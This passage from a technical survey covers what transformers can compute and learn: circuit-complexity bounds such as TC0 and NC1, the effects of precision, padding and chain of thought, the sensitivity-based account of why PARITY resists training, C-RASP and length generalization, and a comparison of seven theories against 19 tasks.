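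The order of rounding explains why MAJORITY falls within the first upper bound but not the other two. Position information and letting the vectors grow, not the order of rounding, explain why AC0 contains languages that the counting logic lacks and why two models that round in the same way have such different upper bounds.

Even without position encodings, a second layer can sometimes compensate for vanishing attention weights. Suppose a head must detect whether an a occurred earlier, but its weights vanish when there are too many a's. Li and Cotterell add a second layer that attends only to a's at which the first layer detected an earlier a. There are never many of these, so the second layer's weights do not vanish. Either layer can then signal that an a occurred.

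The order of rounding also matters for the log-precision theorem, because Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the sum is computed exactly and then rounded once. Li and colleagues proved that the TC0 bound still holds with rounding after every addition if the numbers are fixed-point, but they left the question open for floating-point numbers.

### More than log n bits

Chiang showed that transformers mostly remain in TC0 even when they compute with exact numbers instead of log precision. For average-hard attention with rational weights and no layer normalization, he needs no approximation and writes every number as a fraction of two integers. Averaging n fractions requires a common denominator, so each layer can make the integers about n times as long. With 10-bit position encodings, 1,000 tokens and two layers, each integer might have around ten million bits. But the depth is fixed, so the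 length remains polynomial in n, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide integers of polynomial length.

Softmax needs the exponential function, whose values are generally irrational. Chiang approximates it with the first terms of its Taylor series and proves that softmax transformers with polynomially many bits of precision also stay in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. The same holds for softmax transformers on exact real numbers if their output always stays at least 2^−q(n) away from the threshold between accepting and rejecting, for some polynomial q. This condition is very weak. In Chiang and Cholak's PARITY network, for example, the distance to the threshold shrinks only as fast as 1/n². The result does not cover exact softmax networks whose outputs come closer to the threshold than any such 2^−q(n) bound allows.

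These results nearly settle which regular languages average-hard attention can recognize. Each regular language is either complete for NC1, like the cup task, or belongs to ACC0, a class inside TC0 whose circuits can count modulo a fixed number. With suitable position encodings, average-hard transformers without layer normalization recognize every regular language in ACC0, but none of the NC1-complete ones unless TC0 = NC1.

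In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) studied which of these modelling choices matter when a transformer receives polynomially many blank tokens after the input. They allowed a different network for each input length, as long as a logspace machine can generate it. At constant depth, such transformers recognize exactly logspace-uniform AC0 if the precision is constant and exactly logspace-uniform TC0 if it is logarithmic or higher. This is true for both average-hard and softmax attention. The length of the vectors doesn't matter either, provided that each vector has at least about log n bits in total. Longer vectors cannot make up for constant precision, because the network still cannot count without limit.

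### Padding, extra layers and chains of thought

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* left open whether transformers can solve everything in TC0. As a first step, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed transformers that evaluate any TC0 circuit of a given depth if the input includes a description of the circuit. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), they answered the question for padded transformers, proving that average-hard transformers with polynomially many blank tokens recognize exactly the languages in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0.

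Their construction evaluates a sentence of majority logic. If the sentence has k variables and the input has n tokens, the construction adds n^k blank tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. Three variables and 100 input tokens require a million blanks. To decide whether a statement holds for at least half of the positions j, a token attends equally to all tokens that agree with it on every variable except j, and computes the fraction for which the statement is true. The upper bound still applies because the padded input is only polynomially longer and passes through the same fixed number of layers.

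Without padding, a transformer probably cannot compute every function in TC0. Each attention layer compares about n² pairs of positions, while TC0 includes circuits of size n^10 or n^100. Svete and colleagues conjecture that unpadded transformers of modest size cannot compute some functions in the class, unless smaller circuits turn out to be as powerful as larger ones.

Additional layers take a transformer beyond TC0 if their number grows with the input length, because the depth of the circuit then grows too. In the cup task, the network can combine the shuffles in pairs, as an NC1 circuit combines the bits of PARITY. The steps of any finite automaton combine in the same way, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved in separate work that transformers whose depth grows as log n recognize all regular languages. These transformers can repeat one block of layers instead of adding new ones, so the number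 of weights stays the same. With padding and about (log n)^d repetitions, transformers recognize exactly the languages in TC^d, the class defined by threshold circuits whose depth grows at that rate.

The parallelism tradeoff is proved for architectures with constant depth, not for parallel architectures in general. Pairwise combination is still highly parallel, taking only 20 rounds for a million tokens, yet it can solve problems outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1.

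Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude chain of thought, in which the model takes its own output as input, from their theorem. The network can process blank tokens all at once because they are known in advance, but it must generate the ninth token of a chain before it can start on the tenth. Li and colleagues use these sequential steps to evaluate a circuit of any depth, one gate per token. The position encoding specifies the next gate and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches their values, the feedforward network computes the gate's output, and the model outputs the result as the next token.

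With polynomially many tokens, this construction reaches P/poly, the class of problems that have polynomial-size circuits. This class is larger than P and includes some undecidable languages, because Li and colleagues allow the networks for different input lengths to be unrelated. With one fixed network for all input lengths, Merrill and Sabharwal obtained exactly P in 2024. Such a network can simulate a Turing machine step by step, but it cannot solve problems outside P because an ordinary computer can generate each token in polynomial time.

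Li and colleagues show that log-precision transformers with fixed-point numbers stay in TC0 even with about log n intermediate steps. Their argument is that if a model generates log n tokens, each a 0 or a 1, there are only n possible chains, so a circuit can test all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would generate.

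## Whether the bounds predict what transformers learn and do

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem places transformers inside TC0 but doesn't predict which problems in TC0 a trained transformer will solve. PARITY lies in TC0, and Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights that recognize it, yet training has repeatedly failed to find such weights. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, point out that PARITY also has simple representations in uniform threshold circuits and in majority logic, so these bounds don't predict the difficulty. Older recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, learn PARITY easily and generalize to longer strings, so the difficulty comes from the transformer and not from the task alone.

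The theorem also concerns exact answers on arbitrarily long inputs in a single pass. Real inputs are limited in length, occasional errors are often tolerable, and many current models generate many intermediate tokens before they answer.

Merrill and Sabharwal concede most of this. Strobl and colleagues defend the study of expressivity on the grounds that training cannot succeed at a task that no weights solve. This defence does not cover PARITY, because weights that solve it exist. Explaining why training fails to find them requires a theory of learnability.

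### Why training misses sensitive functions

Hahn and Rofin trace the failure to sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function f on a string x, written s(x, f), is the number of bits in x that would change the answer if flipped. The average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length n:

as_n(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σₓ s(x, f).

Flipping any bit changes the answer for PARITY, so its average sensitivity is n. For MAJORITY, a flip can change the answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal, and the average sensitivity grows as √n. On strings of 1,001 bits, the average sensitivity is about 25 for MAJORITY and 1,001 for PARITY.

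Hahn's lemma implies that changing one input bit normally moves the final vector of a softmax transformer by only about 1/n. A network that responds fully to every bit must amplify this change, either with large weights or with layer normalization, which greatly enlarges a vector whose entries are almost equal. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for weights of a given size, the average squared amplification must be at least proportional to as_n(f)/√(n log n), apart from a small correction. This lower bound grows almost as fast as √n for PARITY but does not grow with n for MAJORITY.

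Such amplification is fragile because almost any small change to the weights pushes the nearly equal entries apart, and the network then computes a different and much less sensitive function. To measure this, Hahn and Rofin move the weights a tiny distance in a random direction and average the squared change in the output. Suppose the correct outputs are +1 and −1, and the vectors are long relative to the number of layers. For a network that computes PARITY, the average change on long enough strings is then at least close to 1, however small the move. A network that always outputs 0 has a squared error of exactly 1, so a tiny change to the correct weights can remove their advantage over always outputting 0.

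The solution to PARITY is therefore a sharp, isolated minimum of the training error, and gradient descent, which follows the local slope, is unlikely to find it. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the minima became sharper for PARITY as the training strings grew longer, but not for MAJORITY. The problem disappears if the network can write down intermediate results, because each new result then depends on only two symbols, the previous result and the next bit.

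Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied how likely random initialization is to produce a sensitive function. They count the strings on which no single bit flip changes the answer. PARITY has none, nor does FIRST, whose answer always depends on the first bit, while MAJORITY has exponentially many. They proved that a transformer with random weights has, with probability 1, at least n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such strings at every large enough length n, where D is the dimension of its vectors and L its number of layers. Random initialization therefore almost surely does not produce a function with fewer. This reflects a bias of transformers, because a Boolean function chosen completely at random has no such strings about 37% of the time.

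The theorem is less informative about practical lengths. With four layers and vectors of 256 numbers, the formula gives about n^26.9, which exceeds the number of strings of length n until n passes 200, so the theorem cannot apply to such a network on shorter inputs. The theorem also rules out FIRST at large enough lengths, although Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn FIRST reliably at moderate lengths.

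The theorem assumes layer normalization with the constant ε set to 0. Kövér and colleagues proved that when ε is above 0, as it is in practice, no transformer with bounded weights can keep a fixed gap between acceptance and rejection at all lengths, unless its answer eventually stops depending on the input. That result rules out both MAJORITY and PARITY, so it cannot explain why transformers learn only one of them.

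Training also does not choose weights at random. Only one of infinitely many straight lines fits noiseless linear data exactly, but it is easy to find because nearby lines fit nearly as well. For PARITY, weights near a solution fail on long strings. Hahn and Rofin's sharpness result therefore explains more of the difficulty of learning PARITY than the small volume of solutions does.

### C-RASP and longer inputs

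Average sensitivity applies only to Boolean functions of bit strings. Researchers who want to predict length generalization, meaning correct answers on inputs longer than those in training, mostly use C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far have some property. It can add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with AND, OR and NOT. For example, two checks recognize balanced brackets of one type:

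1. At every position, the number of opening brackets so far is at least the number of closing brackets.
2. At the end, the two numbers are equal.

Heads that spread their attention evenly can compare such counts, so every C-RASP program compiles into a softmax transformer. A C-RASP program for MAJORITY needs only one comparison, but no C-RASP program computes PARITY, because C-RASP cannot test whether an unbounded count is odd.

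Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that transformers generalize to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that have short programs in a related language. In 2025 Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for C-RASP and an idealized learner, which picks the simplest transformer that fits every input up to a given length. If C-RASP can express the task, this learner gets all longer inputs right once the training inputs are long enough. Experiments have largely agreed with this result. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues call the framework the most predictive they know of in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026).

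Huang's theorem does not specify a sufficient training length. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can compute one from the size of the program, even for programs that nest counts only two deep. With such an algorithm, one could determine whether two programs accept the same strings by comparing them on all strings up to the computed length. One could therefore also determine whether a program accepts any string at all.

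Yang and colleagues show that no algorithm can compute the training length. They turn polynomial equations in whole numbers into C-RASP programs, each of which accepts some string only if its equation has a solution. To represent x · y = z, a string contains a run of x symbols followed by y blocks of x symbols each, so the blocks contain z symbols in total. With some extra markers, the program can use counts to check that all the blocks have the right length. Yuri Matiyasevich showed, in answering Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions, so none can compute the training length either.

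The result also holds for transformers with two or more layers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. If they also round inside attention, a computable bound exists, but it is exponential in the size of the transformer. Yang and colleagues proved this is the best possible bound in the worst case. A one-layer transformer with p-bit numbers can recognize the strings with at least 2^p a's. A learner given only shorter strings cannot distinguish this transformer from one that rejects everything, and for p = 20 it would need strings of more than a million symbols.

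These bounds assume a perfect learner that sees every string up to the training length, so ordinary training cannot do better. But they describe the worst task of a given size, and many tasks are much easier. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers trained on strings of length 50 still worked on strings of length 150.

A restricted form of PARITY, in which a string must contain an odd number of 1s and at most k of them, seems to contradict the C-RASP account. For each k, C-RASP has a program that checks whether the count is 1, 3, 5, and so on up to k, yet transformers fail to generalize to longer strings even for k = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues attribute this failure to the size of the program, which grows in proportion to k. By contrast, a program that tests whether a string has more than k 1s only has to store k, which takes about log k bits.

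For two fragments of C-RASP that cover both tasks, they proved that a number of training strings exponential in program size is enough. This number is exponential in k for restricted PARITY but polynomial in k for the threshold test. Their trained transformers generalized almost perfectly on the threshold test and failed on restricted PARITY at moderate k. The theorem is consistent with this failure but does not imply it, because it gives only an upper bound on the number of strings needed.

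Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) found in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* that using longer training strings can help more than adding more strings. They analyse fixed-precision transformers and, among other learners, one that tries random weights until it fits all the training data. In their bounds, each task has a threshold length C, and strings shorter than C are not guaranteed to distinguish between competing solutions. At length C, almost no random string is guaranteed to be informative, so the guarantee requires a number of strings proportional to s^C for an alphabet of s symbols. Making the strings s times as long reduces that number by a factor of at least (s^C)/2. With two symbols and C = 20, doubling the string length from 20 to 40 reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 500,000. Transformers trained in the ordinary way showed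 a similar trade-off on three families of tasks, but the constants in the formulas are too large to give realistic numbers for actual models.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with what transformers do on 19 tasks. The tasks include PARITY, MAJORITY, looking up a symbol by its position, binary addition, balanced brackets and questions about graphs. Each theory classifies a task as easy or hard, and the researchers derived the classification themselves where none had been published.

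They ran three experiments, in which n is the size of the input:

- **Same length.** They trained four-layer transformers separately at each size from 8 to 256, with 256 to 65,536 examples and five random seeds. They rescaled accuracy on most tasks so that the best constant guess scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%. A task counts as learned if at least one run scores 90% at n = 256.
- **Longer inputs.** They trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding.
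- **Language models.** They gave five pretrained models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, a description of the task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off and sizes up to 128.

The table counts the predictions that held in the same-length experiment. Average sensitivity applies to only nine of the tasks.

| Theory | What limits the network | "Hard" predictions that held | "Easy" predictions that held |
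|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | each head reads one earlier position | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| AC0 | each head reads one position | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| TC0 | fixed depth, with the ability to count | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| C-RASP | each head averages evenly | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
| MPC | positions exchange limited messages in a fixed number of rounds | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | little information passes from the start of the input to the rest | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
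| Sensitivity | training avoids very sensitive functions | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |

In total, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions held, but only 47 of 83 "easy" ones did. Part of this gap comes from the choice of tasks. The transformers failed on 11 of the 19 tasks, so predicting "hard" for every task would have been right 58% of the time. Two tasks that involve deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph account for 12 of the 34 correct "hard" predictions, because all six theories that apply to them predict failure.

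C-RASP predicted best, getting 16 of 19 right at the same length and 13 of 16 on longer inputs. TC0 got 10 of 19 right at the same length. Its nine wrong "easy" predictions confirm that membership in TC0 is a poor guide to what transformers learn, but they do not contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound.

The two correct "hard" predictions also give the theorem only weak support. The transformers failed to find paths even in graphs of eight nodes, and a limit on long inputs is unlikely to explain failures on graphs that small. The suite does not include the cup task, which would have tested the gap between TC0 and NC1 more directly.

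PARITY is the clearest case of a theory making the right prediction for the wrong reason. The bounds based on star-free languages, AC0 and C-RASP all predict that PARITY is hard because their models of a transformer cannot express it. Altabaa and colleagues trained five networks on 65,536 examples of 8-bit strings, and the networks scored between 49.7% and 59.1% on their own training data. Only 256 such strings exist, and networks of this size have more than enough weights to store the answer for each. The networks therefore failed because of training rather than expressivity, and Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to explaining the failure.

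Transformers learned MAJORITY and generalized from 32 bits to 256, contrary to the predictions of the three theories built on hard attention (star-free, AC0 and BAPO). Hahn's theorem and the AC0 bound remain true of unique hard attention, but trained transformers evidently use their ability to average over many positions.

C-RASP's predictions failed on tasks that require looking something up by content. In one-hop induction, the network finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and returns the symbol that followed it. For the string b d a b c a, the answer is b. A second hop repeats the step from that b and returns d. C-RASP predicts that even one hop is hard, yet transformers learned it, and 5 of the 27 configurations generalized to n = 256. Two hops worked only at n = 8, and three hops never worked, although every other theory that applies predicts that both are easy.

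Altabaa and colleagues attribute C-RASP's error to its evenly spread attention, which cannot select positions by their content. They also constructed a family of lookup tasks for which a C-RASP program must be exponentially larger than a single softmax head. Position encodings may also explain part of the networks' success. The networks that generalized on one hop used relative encodings, which represent the distance between positions, while the version of C-RASP in the comparison has none.

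The results depend on the training set-up. Small transformers trained only on the final answer failed to learn to tell whether a given edge appears in a graph. They succeeded at almost every size when Altabaa and colleagues put the question first and labelled every edge. PARITY over two or three fixed, hidden positions counts as learned, but at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each size from n = 64 upwards. On balanced brackets with one bracket type and no depth limit, the standard network failed beyond n = 64. In the longer-input experiment, one network without position encodings generalized to n = 256, as C-RASP predicts.

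Without reasoning, pretrained language models reliably solved only two kinds of task: checking whether every bit is 1 and finding an edge in a graph. On long inputs, they failed at MAJORITY and at looking up a symbol by its position, both of which the small transformers had learned. TC0 correctly predicted only 4 of 17 outcomes.

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved all the tasks up to n = 128 except brackets, binary addition and one lookup task. The bracket failures probably came from the unusual answer format. The tasks it solved include both path-finding tasks and PARITY. Path-finding is probably outside TC0, so solving it fits the theorems that intermediate steps add expressive power. A single pass can compute PARITY, which is in TC0, but training does not find that solution, and the intermediate steps make up for this.
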